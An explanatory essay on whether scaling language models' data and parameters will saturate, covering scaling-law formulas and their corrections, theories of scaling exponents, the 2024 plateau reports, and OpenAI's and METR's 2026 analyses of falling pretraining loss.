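# Will Scaling Data and Parameters Saturate, and Would That Require New Architectures?

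## Scaling and the argument that it will run out

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Since about 2018, developers have improved these models largely by increasing the size of the network, the amount of text it learns from, and the computation used to train it. Researchers call this scaling, and they call the regular curves along which performance improves with size scaling laws. Many researchers expect the gains to level off, because the supply of text is finite or because each further gain takes more resources than the last. Some of them conclude that progress will then depend on networks of a different design.

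### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, often words or parts of words, and its basic task is to predict the next one. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "chocolate". Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the real text.

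Suppose each word is one token and a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.25 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like" (these numbers are invented). The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (2.996, 1.386 and 3.912), or 2.76. A better model might give the same words 0.10, 0.40 and 0.05, for a loss of 2.07. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, about 16 for the weaker model and 8 for the better one. A model would have a perplexity of 16 if it always gave equal probability to 16 tokens, including the correct one.

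Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* that loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, not on how that token ranks against the others. If the correct token is "chocolate" and the model gives it a probability of 0.05, the loss is the same whether "chocolate" is the most probable token or "it" is, at 0.30. But a model that always outputs its most probable token will write "chocolate" in the first case and "it" in the second.

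Training changes a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The usual measure of training effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts it at about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, two to make the prediction and roughly four to work out how each parameter should change. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

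Nearly all current language models use the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. An architecture is the fixed design that determines which operations a network performs and how they connect. The transformer's central operation, attention, lets the network weigh all the earlier tokens in a passage when it predicts the next one.

Next-token prediction on a very large corpus is only the first stage of training, called pretraining. The later stages, called post-training, include reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as creating a model's abilities and post-training as drawing them out. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as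 giving the model access to it.

Post-training also produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes the caveat in Pachocki's post that these models' abilities rose drastically although the loss did not fall. A model can therefore get much better at its tasks without a lower pretraining loss.

### Scaling laws since 2017

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu made the first broad measurements in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, training networks on increasingly large datasets in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four fields error fell along a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut it by the same proportion, which was about 4 per cent for models that predicted whole words. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, then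 found the same kind of curve in transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, where doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and was more than ten times the size of any earlier network. Gwern, who was also surprised, writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the diminishing returns many people expected did not appear. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that developers had been dividing their compute badly between parameters and training tokens, which should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by building Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher but used the same compute budget, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

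The models of the time had grown in parameters, while their training text had stayed at around 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues list the sizes below, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
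| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over time. The earlier team had used a schedule of the same length for every run and measured losses partway through. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length, so extra data seemed to matter less than it did. Many of the earlier models were also very small.

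The correction greatly strengthens the argument that scaling will run out. A hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text under the 2022 rule, but little more than three times as much under the 2020 rule, which made a shortage seem far off. The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers now train small models on far more text than this ratio calls for because smaller models are cheaper to run, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

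Hestness and colleagues could not explain the slopes of their scaling curves. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer what they call the first theory to predict those slopes when data is the limit. They work from two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Their predictions matched models they trained from scratch on two small collections of text, far below the scale of a commercial system. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, review more than 50 studies and warn that the laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training strategies.

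### The argument in premises

The argument for expecting scaling to run out, and for turning to new architectures when it does, has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Language models have improved so far largely because developers gave them more parameters and more text.
2. Those inputs will stop growing, because text is finite or because further growth will cost too much.
3. No other source of data, and no gain in efficiency, will take their place.
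4. A model with stronger built-in assumptions gets more out of each example.

Therefore further progress will need new architectures with more structure built in.

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, agrees with much of this argument. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that pretraining data is finite and that an "age of scaling" was giving way to an age of research, The Decoder reported.

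Premise 1 fits the years up to GPT-4's release in 2023 better than the years since. Each new GPT had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-5 broke the pattern in summer 2025, using less pretraining compute than its predecessor. OpenAI's published losses are further evidence of the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that they hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Loss then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. If the curve is accurate, premise 1 holds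 only in a looser form that counts all compute, including that used for reinforcement learning, among the inputs.

Premise 2 gives two reasons, and either could take effect first. Text could run short while money was still plentiful. Cost could also become the limit first, since at Kaplan and colleagues' rate a thousandfold increase in parameters leaves the loss at about 59 per cent of where it began. A pause in scaling could also be mistaken for a limit. Transformer quotes an estimate by Josh You, of the research organisation Epoch AI, that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) at the start of 2025. Continuing the old trend would have tied up at least 200,000 of them, probably for months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, and reasoning offered cheaper gains for the time being. On this account, neither a shortage of text nor a flattening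 curve caused the pause in pretraining growth.

Premise 3 fails if even one substitute keeps pace with demand. Models can write training text themselves, and reinforcement learning can use problems whose answers a program checks. Hoffmann and colleagues mention retrieval, which lets a model look up passages as it works. In one earlier system, this increased the number of tokens effectively seen in training about tenfold. The other route is to use compute more efficiently. Sengupta and colleagues cite a study in which mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, were up to 40 times more efficient in compute than ordinary transformers. Mixture-of-experts is a change of architecture, though it saves compute without building in any assumption about language, so the argument's conclusion has to mean something narrower than "a new design".

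The remaining premise, premise 4, is the only one of the four that concerns architecture. Built-in assumptions, or inductive bias, lead a learner to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data, and when the assumptions are right the learner needs fewer examples. Hestness and colleagues compared recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, with appreciably different designs. Some designs had lower error than others, but all of them improved at almost exactly the same rate as the data grew. At the slope they measured for word models, a design that cut the loss by 5 per cent would help as much as training on about 2.2 times as much text. That gain comes only once, and afterwards the loss falls with more data at the same rate as before. Hestness and colleagues wrote that changing the slope itself would bring immense improvements for language, but they knew of nothing that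 did it. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right that the statistics of text alone fix the slope, and if their result extends to large models, a new architecture may not be able to change it at all.

### A slowdown without a new design, and a new design without a slowdown

Premises 1 to 3 support a forecast that progress will slow, but they give no reason to think that a better architecture exists or that anyone will find it. Hestness and colleagues presented larger datasets and more computation as the lower-risk complement to the search for new architectures, because advances in design often depend on "unreliable epiphany". A shortage of text would make researchers want a better architecture more and would probably move money towards the search, but the transformer could still remain the best design available for years after the shortage began, while progress stayed slow.

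Researchers have already switched architectures once while the old one was still improving with scale. In 2017, the year the transformer appeared, Hestness and colleagues measured recurrent networks and found that none of their real applications had yet reached the point where more data stops helping. The transformer also has less built-in structure in one respect, since a recurrent network has to take its tokens in order and attention can reach any earlier token directly.

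Something similar may be under way now. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its loss during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He has an interest in that forecast because it concerns his own company's field, and the advances could as easily be better training methods or data mixes as new architectures. But under his forecast, new ideas would arrive while the loss is falling faster than before, without a shortage to prompt them.

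## What saturation can mean

Whether scaling is saturating depends on what has levelled off. The word can refer to at least five situations:

1. Diminishing returns: each further gain takes more compute than the last, along a curve that keeps its shape.
2. A floor: the loss nears a value that no model could beat, because text is partly unpredictable.
3. A bend: the curve departs from the power law that described it at smaller scales.
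4. A benchmark ceiling: models score so close to full marks on a test that the test can no longer register improvement.
5. A poor bargain: a further gain is available but costs more than it is worth.

Progress can stay steady despite diminishing returns if compute keeps growing, and despite benchmark ceilings if someone writes harder tests. If scaling costs too much for the gain it brings, progress can continue if developers find a cheaper way to get the same gain. If loss reached a floor, next-token prediction would stop improving, though what models can do might still improve. A bend in a scaling curve can mean slower or faster improvement, since some curves get steeper.

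### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their 400-odd training runs in one formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. Together, the two penalties make up the reducible loss. The exponents α and β set how fast the penalties shrink as parameters and text increase. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling the parameters or the text removes about a fifth of the corresponding penalty.

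The original constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point, and refitted the same formula.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Corrected (2024) | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

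The 2022 paper rounds the exponents to 0.34 and 0.28, and the extra digits come from comments in its source file. The rounding makes the data penalty about 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens and accounts for most of the poor fit to the recovered runs. The rest came from the fitting program, which averaged its errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The result was so small that the program stopped too early. One of the paper's lead authors has confirmed this mistake.

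The corrected constants also remove an inconsistency. The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods pointed to about 20, the ratio they chose for Chinchilla. The corrected constants also give about 20. They are still quite uncertain because they were estimated from only 240 runs. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, Besiroglu and colleagues find that the best ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 40. They excluded five runs that the formula fitted badly, and including those runs makes the estimates less certain.

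### Diminishing returns along an unchanged curve

Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. Suppose the developer raises N by 1 per cent and lowers D by 1 per cent to pay for it. The parameter penalty falls by about α per cent of itself, and the data penalty rises by about β per cent of itself. At the best division of the budget these effects cancel:

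α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The penalties therefore keep a fixed ratio as the budget grows, so both must halve for the reducible loss to halve. Halving the parameter penalty takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes 2^(1/β) times as many tokens. Training compute C is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it must grow by a factor of 2^(1/α + 1/β). The reducible loss is therefore proportional to C^(−1/(1/α + 1/β)), which simplifies to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

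With the original constants, this compute exponent is about 0.15. Halving the reducible loss then takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.4 times the tokens, or nearly 90 times the compute. With the corrected constants, the exponent is about 0.18, and the same halving takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or about 50 times the compute. A second halving takes another factor of about 50, for a total of about 2,400. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) treats the best split between parameters and tokens as equal within the margin of error. Then α equals β, and the compute exponent is half of either.

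None of this implies a slowdown. If compute grew fourfold every year, the reducible loss would fall by 22 per cent every year for as long as the formula held. That rate would drop only if compute grew more slowly, which depends on the supply of money, chips and text.

### A plateau above the floor

A different kind of saturation appears when one input stops growing. If D stays fixed while N grows without limit, the parameter penalty shrinks to zero but the data penalty remains, so the loss levels off at E + B/D^β. The table below shows this for 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount DeepMind used for Chinchilla, using the corrected constants. The last column gives the loss if the developer instead divides the same compute optimally between parameters and new text.

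| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters if text is fixed | Loss if text is fixed | Loss if both grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 700 billion | 1.929 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 7 trillion | 1.909 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.892 | 1.817 |

If the amount of text is fixed, adding parameters cannot bring the loss below 1.892. A developer with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute can get below that level by also finding nine to ten times as much text. On a graph of loss against parameters, the plateau would look exactly like a floor, although more text would lower it. Saturation would take this form if developers ran out of text but not money. The calculation assumes that the model trains on each text once, and developers can lower the plateau somewhat by reusing text.

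Estimates of the true floor, E, are much less certain. The original constants put it at 1.69, which leaves Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.23. The corrected constants put it at 1.82 and leave 0.16. When Besiroglu and colleagues kept the five badly fitting runs, E rose to 1.89, leaving 0.12. These estimates differ by about as much as Chinchilla still had to gain, so fits of this kind cannot show how close a model is to the limit. Pachocki of OpenAI accepts that nobody knows the floor for his company's test text either. Mint reports that he expects apparent progress to slow near the floor, while each smaller reduction in loss corresponds to a larger leap in ability.

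A new architecture would help little once the loss had reached a true floor. Hoffmann and colleagues define E as the loss of the best possible predictor of any design, given a limited stretch of earlier text. A design that could use more earlier text might have a lower floor, since the added context can make the next token easier to guess. Otherwise, building structure into a model cannot take the loss below E, because the best possible predictor already has perfect knowledge of how text behaves.

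### Why the loss follows a power law

The formula describes the curve but doesn't explain what sets the exponents. A better architecture could lower A and B, which shifts the curve down, or raise α and β, which makes it steeper. On the corrected constants, cutting both A and B by a tenth would reduce the loss as much as using 1.8 times the compute, at every scale. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that their exponents are lower than the value of about one half that simple mathematical models suggest, and they urge later researchers to raise them. With both exponents at one half, halving the reducible loss would take only 16 times the compute.

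*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) explains the exponent for parameters by geometry. Real data usually varies in far fewer independent ways than its raw size suggests, and the number of these ways is called its intrinsic dimension, d. Suppose a network divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and fits a straight-line approximation in each. Halving the width of the cells takes four times as many cells in two dimensions and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The error shrinks with the square of the width, and the loss shrinks with the square of the error, so halving the width divides the loss by 16. If the number of cells grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

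They tested this by training small "student" networks to imitate a random "teacher" network whose number of inputs fixed d, and the measured exponents closely matched the prediction. The match is weaker for language. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076, which is not comparable with α above because it applies to the whole loss with no floor subtracted. That exponent implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 inside GPT-type models. The gap is consistent with their theory, since 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, but it shows that the theory predicts the exponent for language only loosely.

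"A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold" argues that architecture can change the scaling exponent only by representing the data in fewer dimensions. It takes the similar slopes of recurrent networks and transformers as a sign that new designs seldom do this. Structure can help when the data consists of independent parts. If a network handles each part separately, its exponent depends only on the dimension of the largest part, so two independent parts of ten dimensions each would give an exponent of 0.4, while a single block of twenty would give 0.2. But the student networks learned to separate such parts without having the separation built in.

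Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that prediction draws on many separate skills and facts, that a network either has or lacks each one, and that it learns the most useful ones first. For example, continuing "2534 + 7261 =" needs arithmetic, and continuing a conversation between two physicists needs physics. Suppose the k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−z). A model with the first n skills then has a reducible loss proportional to n^(−(z−1)), which is a power law. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for parameters is z − 1. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, rare skills need much more text, and the exponent for data is (z − 1)/z. A better architecture might pack each skill into fewer parameters, but that would lower the loss curve without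 changing its exponent.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested its idea on an artificial task made of 500 sub-tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each sub-task abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly because the jumps came at different times. The evidence from language is weaker. When the predictions of a 19-million-parameter model were sorted into apparent skills, the sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the measurement uncertainty was at least 0.2.

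The data exponent is a harder test of the theory. An α of 0.348 implies a β of 0.26, which is close to the original estimate of 0.285 but well below the corrected 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps, and proposes alternatives in which the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, affects the exponent.

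*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ranked list of patterns but separates the influences on each exponent. The number of patterns a model can hold grows as N^γ, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how efficiently the architecture uses its parameters. The exponent for parameters becomes γ(z − 1), and the exponent for training steps also depends on the optimiser. The exponent for data remains (z − 1)/z, whatever the architecture. At any moment, the tightest of these limits dominates the loss. The experiments used only synthetic data with 1,000 kinds of token, and gave γ = 0.53.

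The corrected constants give a rough idea of how much a better architecture could achieve if this account held for real text. A β of 0.366 implies that z is 1.58, and an α of 0.348 then implies that γ is 0.60. A perfectly efficient architecture, with γ equal to 1, would raise α to 0.58, and halving the reducible loss would take about 22 times the compute instead of about 50. That would be a large gain while there was enough new text to train on, but it would not steepen the curve of loss against data. To steepen that curve, Zou and colleagues suggest pruning the training set so that rare patterns make up less of it.

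Both of these skill-based theories assume that every architecture has the same list of patterns to learn. If a new architecture learned one rule where a transformer learns a thousand separate cases, its list would be shorter, the patterns would have different frequencies, and the exponent for data could change. The case for built-in structure depends on something like this happening at large scale.

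### Curves that bend

These theories predict a straight line when both axes of the graph are logarithmic. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues argue in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) that many real curves consist of several nearly straight segments joined at breaks. Their formula multiplies the usual power law by one factor for each break, with constants for the break's location, change in slope and sharpness. With no breaks, the formula reduces to a power law plus a floor.

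The extra factors allow shapes that the simpler formulas cannot produce. One is a long flat stretch followed by a sudden improvement, which appears in tasks such as arithmetic. Another is double descent, in which the error falls, rises and then falls again as the model gets larger. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives a simple example in which the error peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of training examples, so that the model can only just fit them all.

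Caballero and colleagues fitted each formula to results at smaller scales and checked its predictions at larger ones. Their own formula, which allows for breaks in the curve, was the most accurate on 69 per cent of image-classification tasks and 75 per cent of language tasks. No other formula was best on more than 14 per cent of either. They acknowledge that a formula with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve, though they usually needed few. A flat stretch or a steady decline in a curve may therefore end, and a fit to small models gives little information about a break at much larger scales.

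The loss of language models shows milder departures from a straight line. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in their results, which they left for later work. Straight lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their data gave different predictions. Michaud and colleagues found that six models in the Pythia family, a set of research models of increasing size, followed one power law, but the largest, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not. That single exception could reflect a bend in the trend or just an unusual training run.

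A formula can also fit the available runs very well and still extrapolate badly. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula explains 99.5 per cent of the variation in one collection of training runs. But when it is used to predict the loss of larger models, its errors are about three times those of a rival formula that couples the effects of parameters and data. When the formulas are fitted to a more limited, L-shaped selection of runs, the Chinchilla formula's errors in the farthest extrapolation are about six times the rival's. When the fit uses the full collection, however, an adjusted version of the Chinchilla formula predicts the farthest results best.

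The advice on how to divide compute has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original method in several ways and still found its guidance robust. It also reports that Hoffmann's team blamed learning-rate schedules for their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues, and that later researchers added differences in how each team counted parameters and compute and how it tuned its runs. Researchers could locate the best division directly because it lies within the range their experiments covered. Claims about saturation at frontier scale usually depend on the floor and the far end of the curve, which lie outside that range.

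### Small falls in loss, large gains in ability

With the corrected constants, 92 per cent of Chinchilla's loss is irreducible. Halving the rest would take about 50 times the compute and lower the total loss from 1.97 to 1.90, or 4 per cent. Someone who looked only at the total might conclude that scaling had stopped working.

A model can keep learning new skills while its average loss barely falls. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens and found that values near zero were by far the most common, because the models were already almost certain of the answer. Most of the average came from tokens with much higher losses. As an invented example, suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.00045. A model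 could learn more than 200 such skills before the average fell by 0.1.

In their theory, doubling the parameters doubles the number of skills a model can hold, but the loss falls by less each time because the new skills are rarer. Returns therefore diminish when measured by loss but not when measured by the number of skills. Which measure matters more depends on how useful the rare skills are. A skill that seldom comes up in ordinary text, such as checking a proof, may be very useful to the people who need it.

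Small improvements also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 95 per cent of the time completes the task about 0.6 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes the task 37 per cent of the time, although the average loss per step has fallen by only 0.04. Michaud and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues suggesting that sudden jumps in ability are an artefact of the metric. All-or-nothing scoring like this would produce such a jump, but the jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done.

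By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4's loss was only about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, yet OpenAI says GPT-4 was the first model to make productive use of written-out reasoning. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the gains, because many other things were improving over the same period. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also treats loss as an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. Forecasting a model's loss is therefore not enough to forecast its abilities. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could predict when a skill will appear if they could estimate how often it helps predict the training text, but nobody can reliably estimate this for large models.

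### Full marks and poor bargains

Test scores have a maximum, and a model close to it can keep improving without a visible change in its score. According to OpenAI, benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had largely saturated in this way by GPT-4. An average score can also hide that a model is near the maximum in some subjects and far from it in others. Chinchilla averaged 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. It scored 91 per cent in high-school government and politics but only 32 per cent in high-school mathematics, where guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent.

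GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model that OpenAI released in February 2025, is an example of poor value for its cost. Many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer that he thinks OpenAI judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Reasoning offered cheaper gains at the time, and better training can also partly make up for smaller size. Sengupta and colleagues describe models with 1.2 to 2.4 billion parameters that rival others with 7 to 13 billion, thanks to more data per parameter and better learning-rate schedules. A developer with such options may stop scaling pretraining even though the loss would have kept falling along the same curve.

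## What frontier models show from 2022 to 2026

### Orion and the plateau reports

In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were gaining less than they had hoped from their newest frontier models, the largest and most capable they could build. According to Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall*, Reuters said this was because the companies had almost run out of text written by people, rising spending was bringing disappointing results, and energy shortages had set back training.

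The most specific account concerned an OpenAI model known internally as Orion. A quarter of the way through training, Orion performed about as well as GPT-4, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But by the end, it had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini model was also improving more slowly than expected, despite more data and compute. Anthropic's schedule for Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, slipped because the model performed worse than the company expected for its size and cost. All of these accounts came from anonymous employees, who were judging the models against their own hopes.

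Without loss figures, outsiders could not tell whether Orion's results reflected a bend in the scaling curve or ordinary diminishing returns. A model sees four times as much text by the end of a training run as it had a quarter of the way through, but on the corrected Chinchilla constants this removes only about 40 per cent of the loss that limited data still caused at the quarter mark. A model that matches its predecessor early in training will therefore disappoint anyone who expects it to keep improving at the same pace.

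The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI disputed the reports. Dario Amodei saw no evidence of levelling off, though he said it could come at any time, and Sam Altman said "There is no wall." Sophie Lebrecht of the Allen Institute for AI told Tech Brew that pretraining performance looked saturated but post-training still had a lot of room to improve. OpenAI was already moving in that direction. Fast Company's *How OpenAI's Jerry Tworek found a new way forward* links the company's first reasoning model, o1, to the scarcity of new data and the expense of more compute.

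OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. By outside estimates, GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has published neither figure. After GPT-4.5, OpenAI stopped making its main models larger for a while, so the GPT models of 2025 provide little evidence about whether larger pretraining runs would have kept producing better models.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, reports the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models, starting with GPT-3.5. A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. OpenAI scored all 13 on the same sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training.

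Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for tracking training runs, explains in an account of GPT-4.5's training that public test questions, or close variants of them, often appear in models' training text. A high score may then reflect memorization. Testing models on OpenAI's private codebase avoids this problem as long as the company keeps that code out of the training data.

The table gives the losses that OpenAI links to particular abilities. The perplexities are calculated from the losses.

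| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Ability that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Models of 2026 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that OpenAI does not name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
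| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Expected next | Unknown |

These perplexities are far lower than those in the chocolate example because code is much easier to predict than conversation. At 0.76, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that the groundbreaking results began once the company switched to a model at about 0.76, with answers to old questions arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks research on deep learning itself could change just as suddenly, so he wants developers to agree on levels of loss that none of them will cross until they can monitor their models better. He did not name a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

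Loss matches ability least closely in the middle of the series. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 but could do far more.

GPT-4.5 looks better in this series than it did to its users. According to Mowshowitz, its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released more than a year later, while GPT-5.2's was still close to GPT-4's. If so, the large pretraining run of 2024 did lower the loss, and OpenAI's later models took that long to match it. This counts against the idea that scaling pretraining had stopped working by the time of the November 2024 reports. It fits better with the idea that the gain was real but too expensive.

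### Seven times as fast

Two days later, METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left out OpenAI's newest internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

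The factor of seven is uncertain. METR puts the range at about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll. One cause of the uncertainty is that the earlier slope averages a sharp drop and a long, nearly flat stretch. In the published numbers, the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, while a line with a slope of 0.022 a year falls by only about 0.07 between the end of 2022 and February 2026. Leaving out GPT-3.5 would make the earlier slope shallower and the factor larger.

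Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI credits the steep fall partly to automation by AI systems, alongside research and compute, and says its latest models had meaningful design input from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that most of the jump came from a backlog of research ideas and unused compute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw considers it close to common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once the company solved the problem, it could use the ideas and the large stock of compute together. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. A very large training run takes three or four, which leaves time for one or more further increases in size. gw does not claim to know that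 this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

A backlog would run out, and the loss would then fall more slowly again, but help from AI systems could grow as the systems improve. If the backlog explanation is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace than either of METR's slopes. The loss fell from 0.99 at the end of 2022 to about 0.76 in late 2026, an average of about 0.06 a year, which is more than twice METR's earlier rate and less than half of the later one.

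Anthropic's figures give some support to the backlog explanation. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A general limit on pretraining should have held back both companies, so the fact that only OpenAI stalled suggests that the causes were largely internal, such as failed training runs or a decision to use its chips elsewhere.

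### Can the curve be trusted?

The measurement artefact that worries Toby Ord could come from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published series may not correct for the change.

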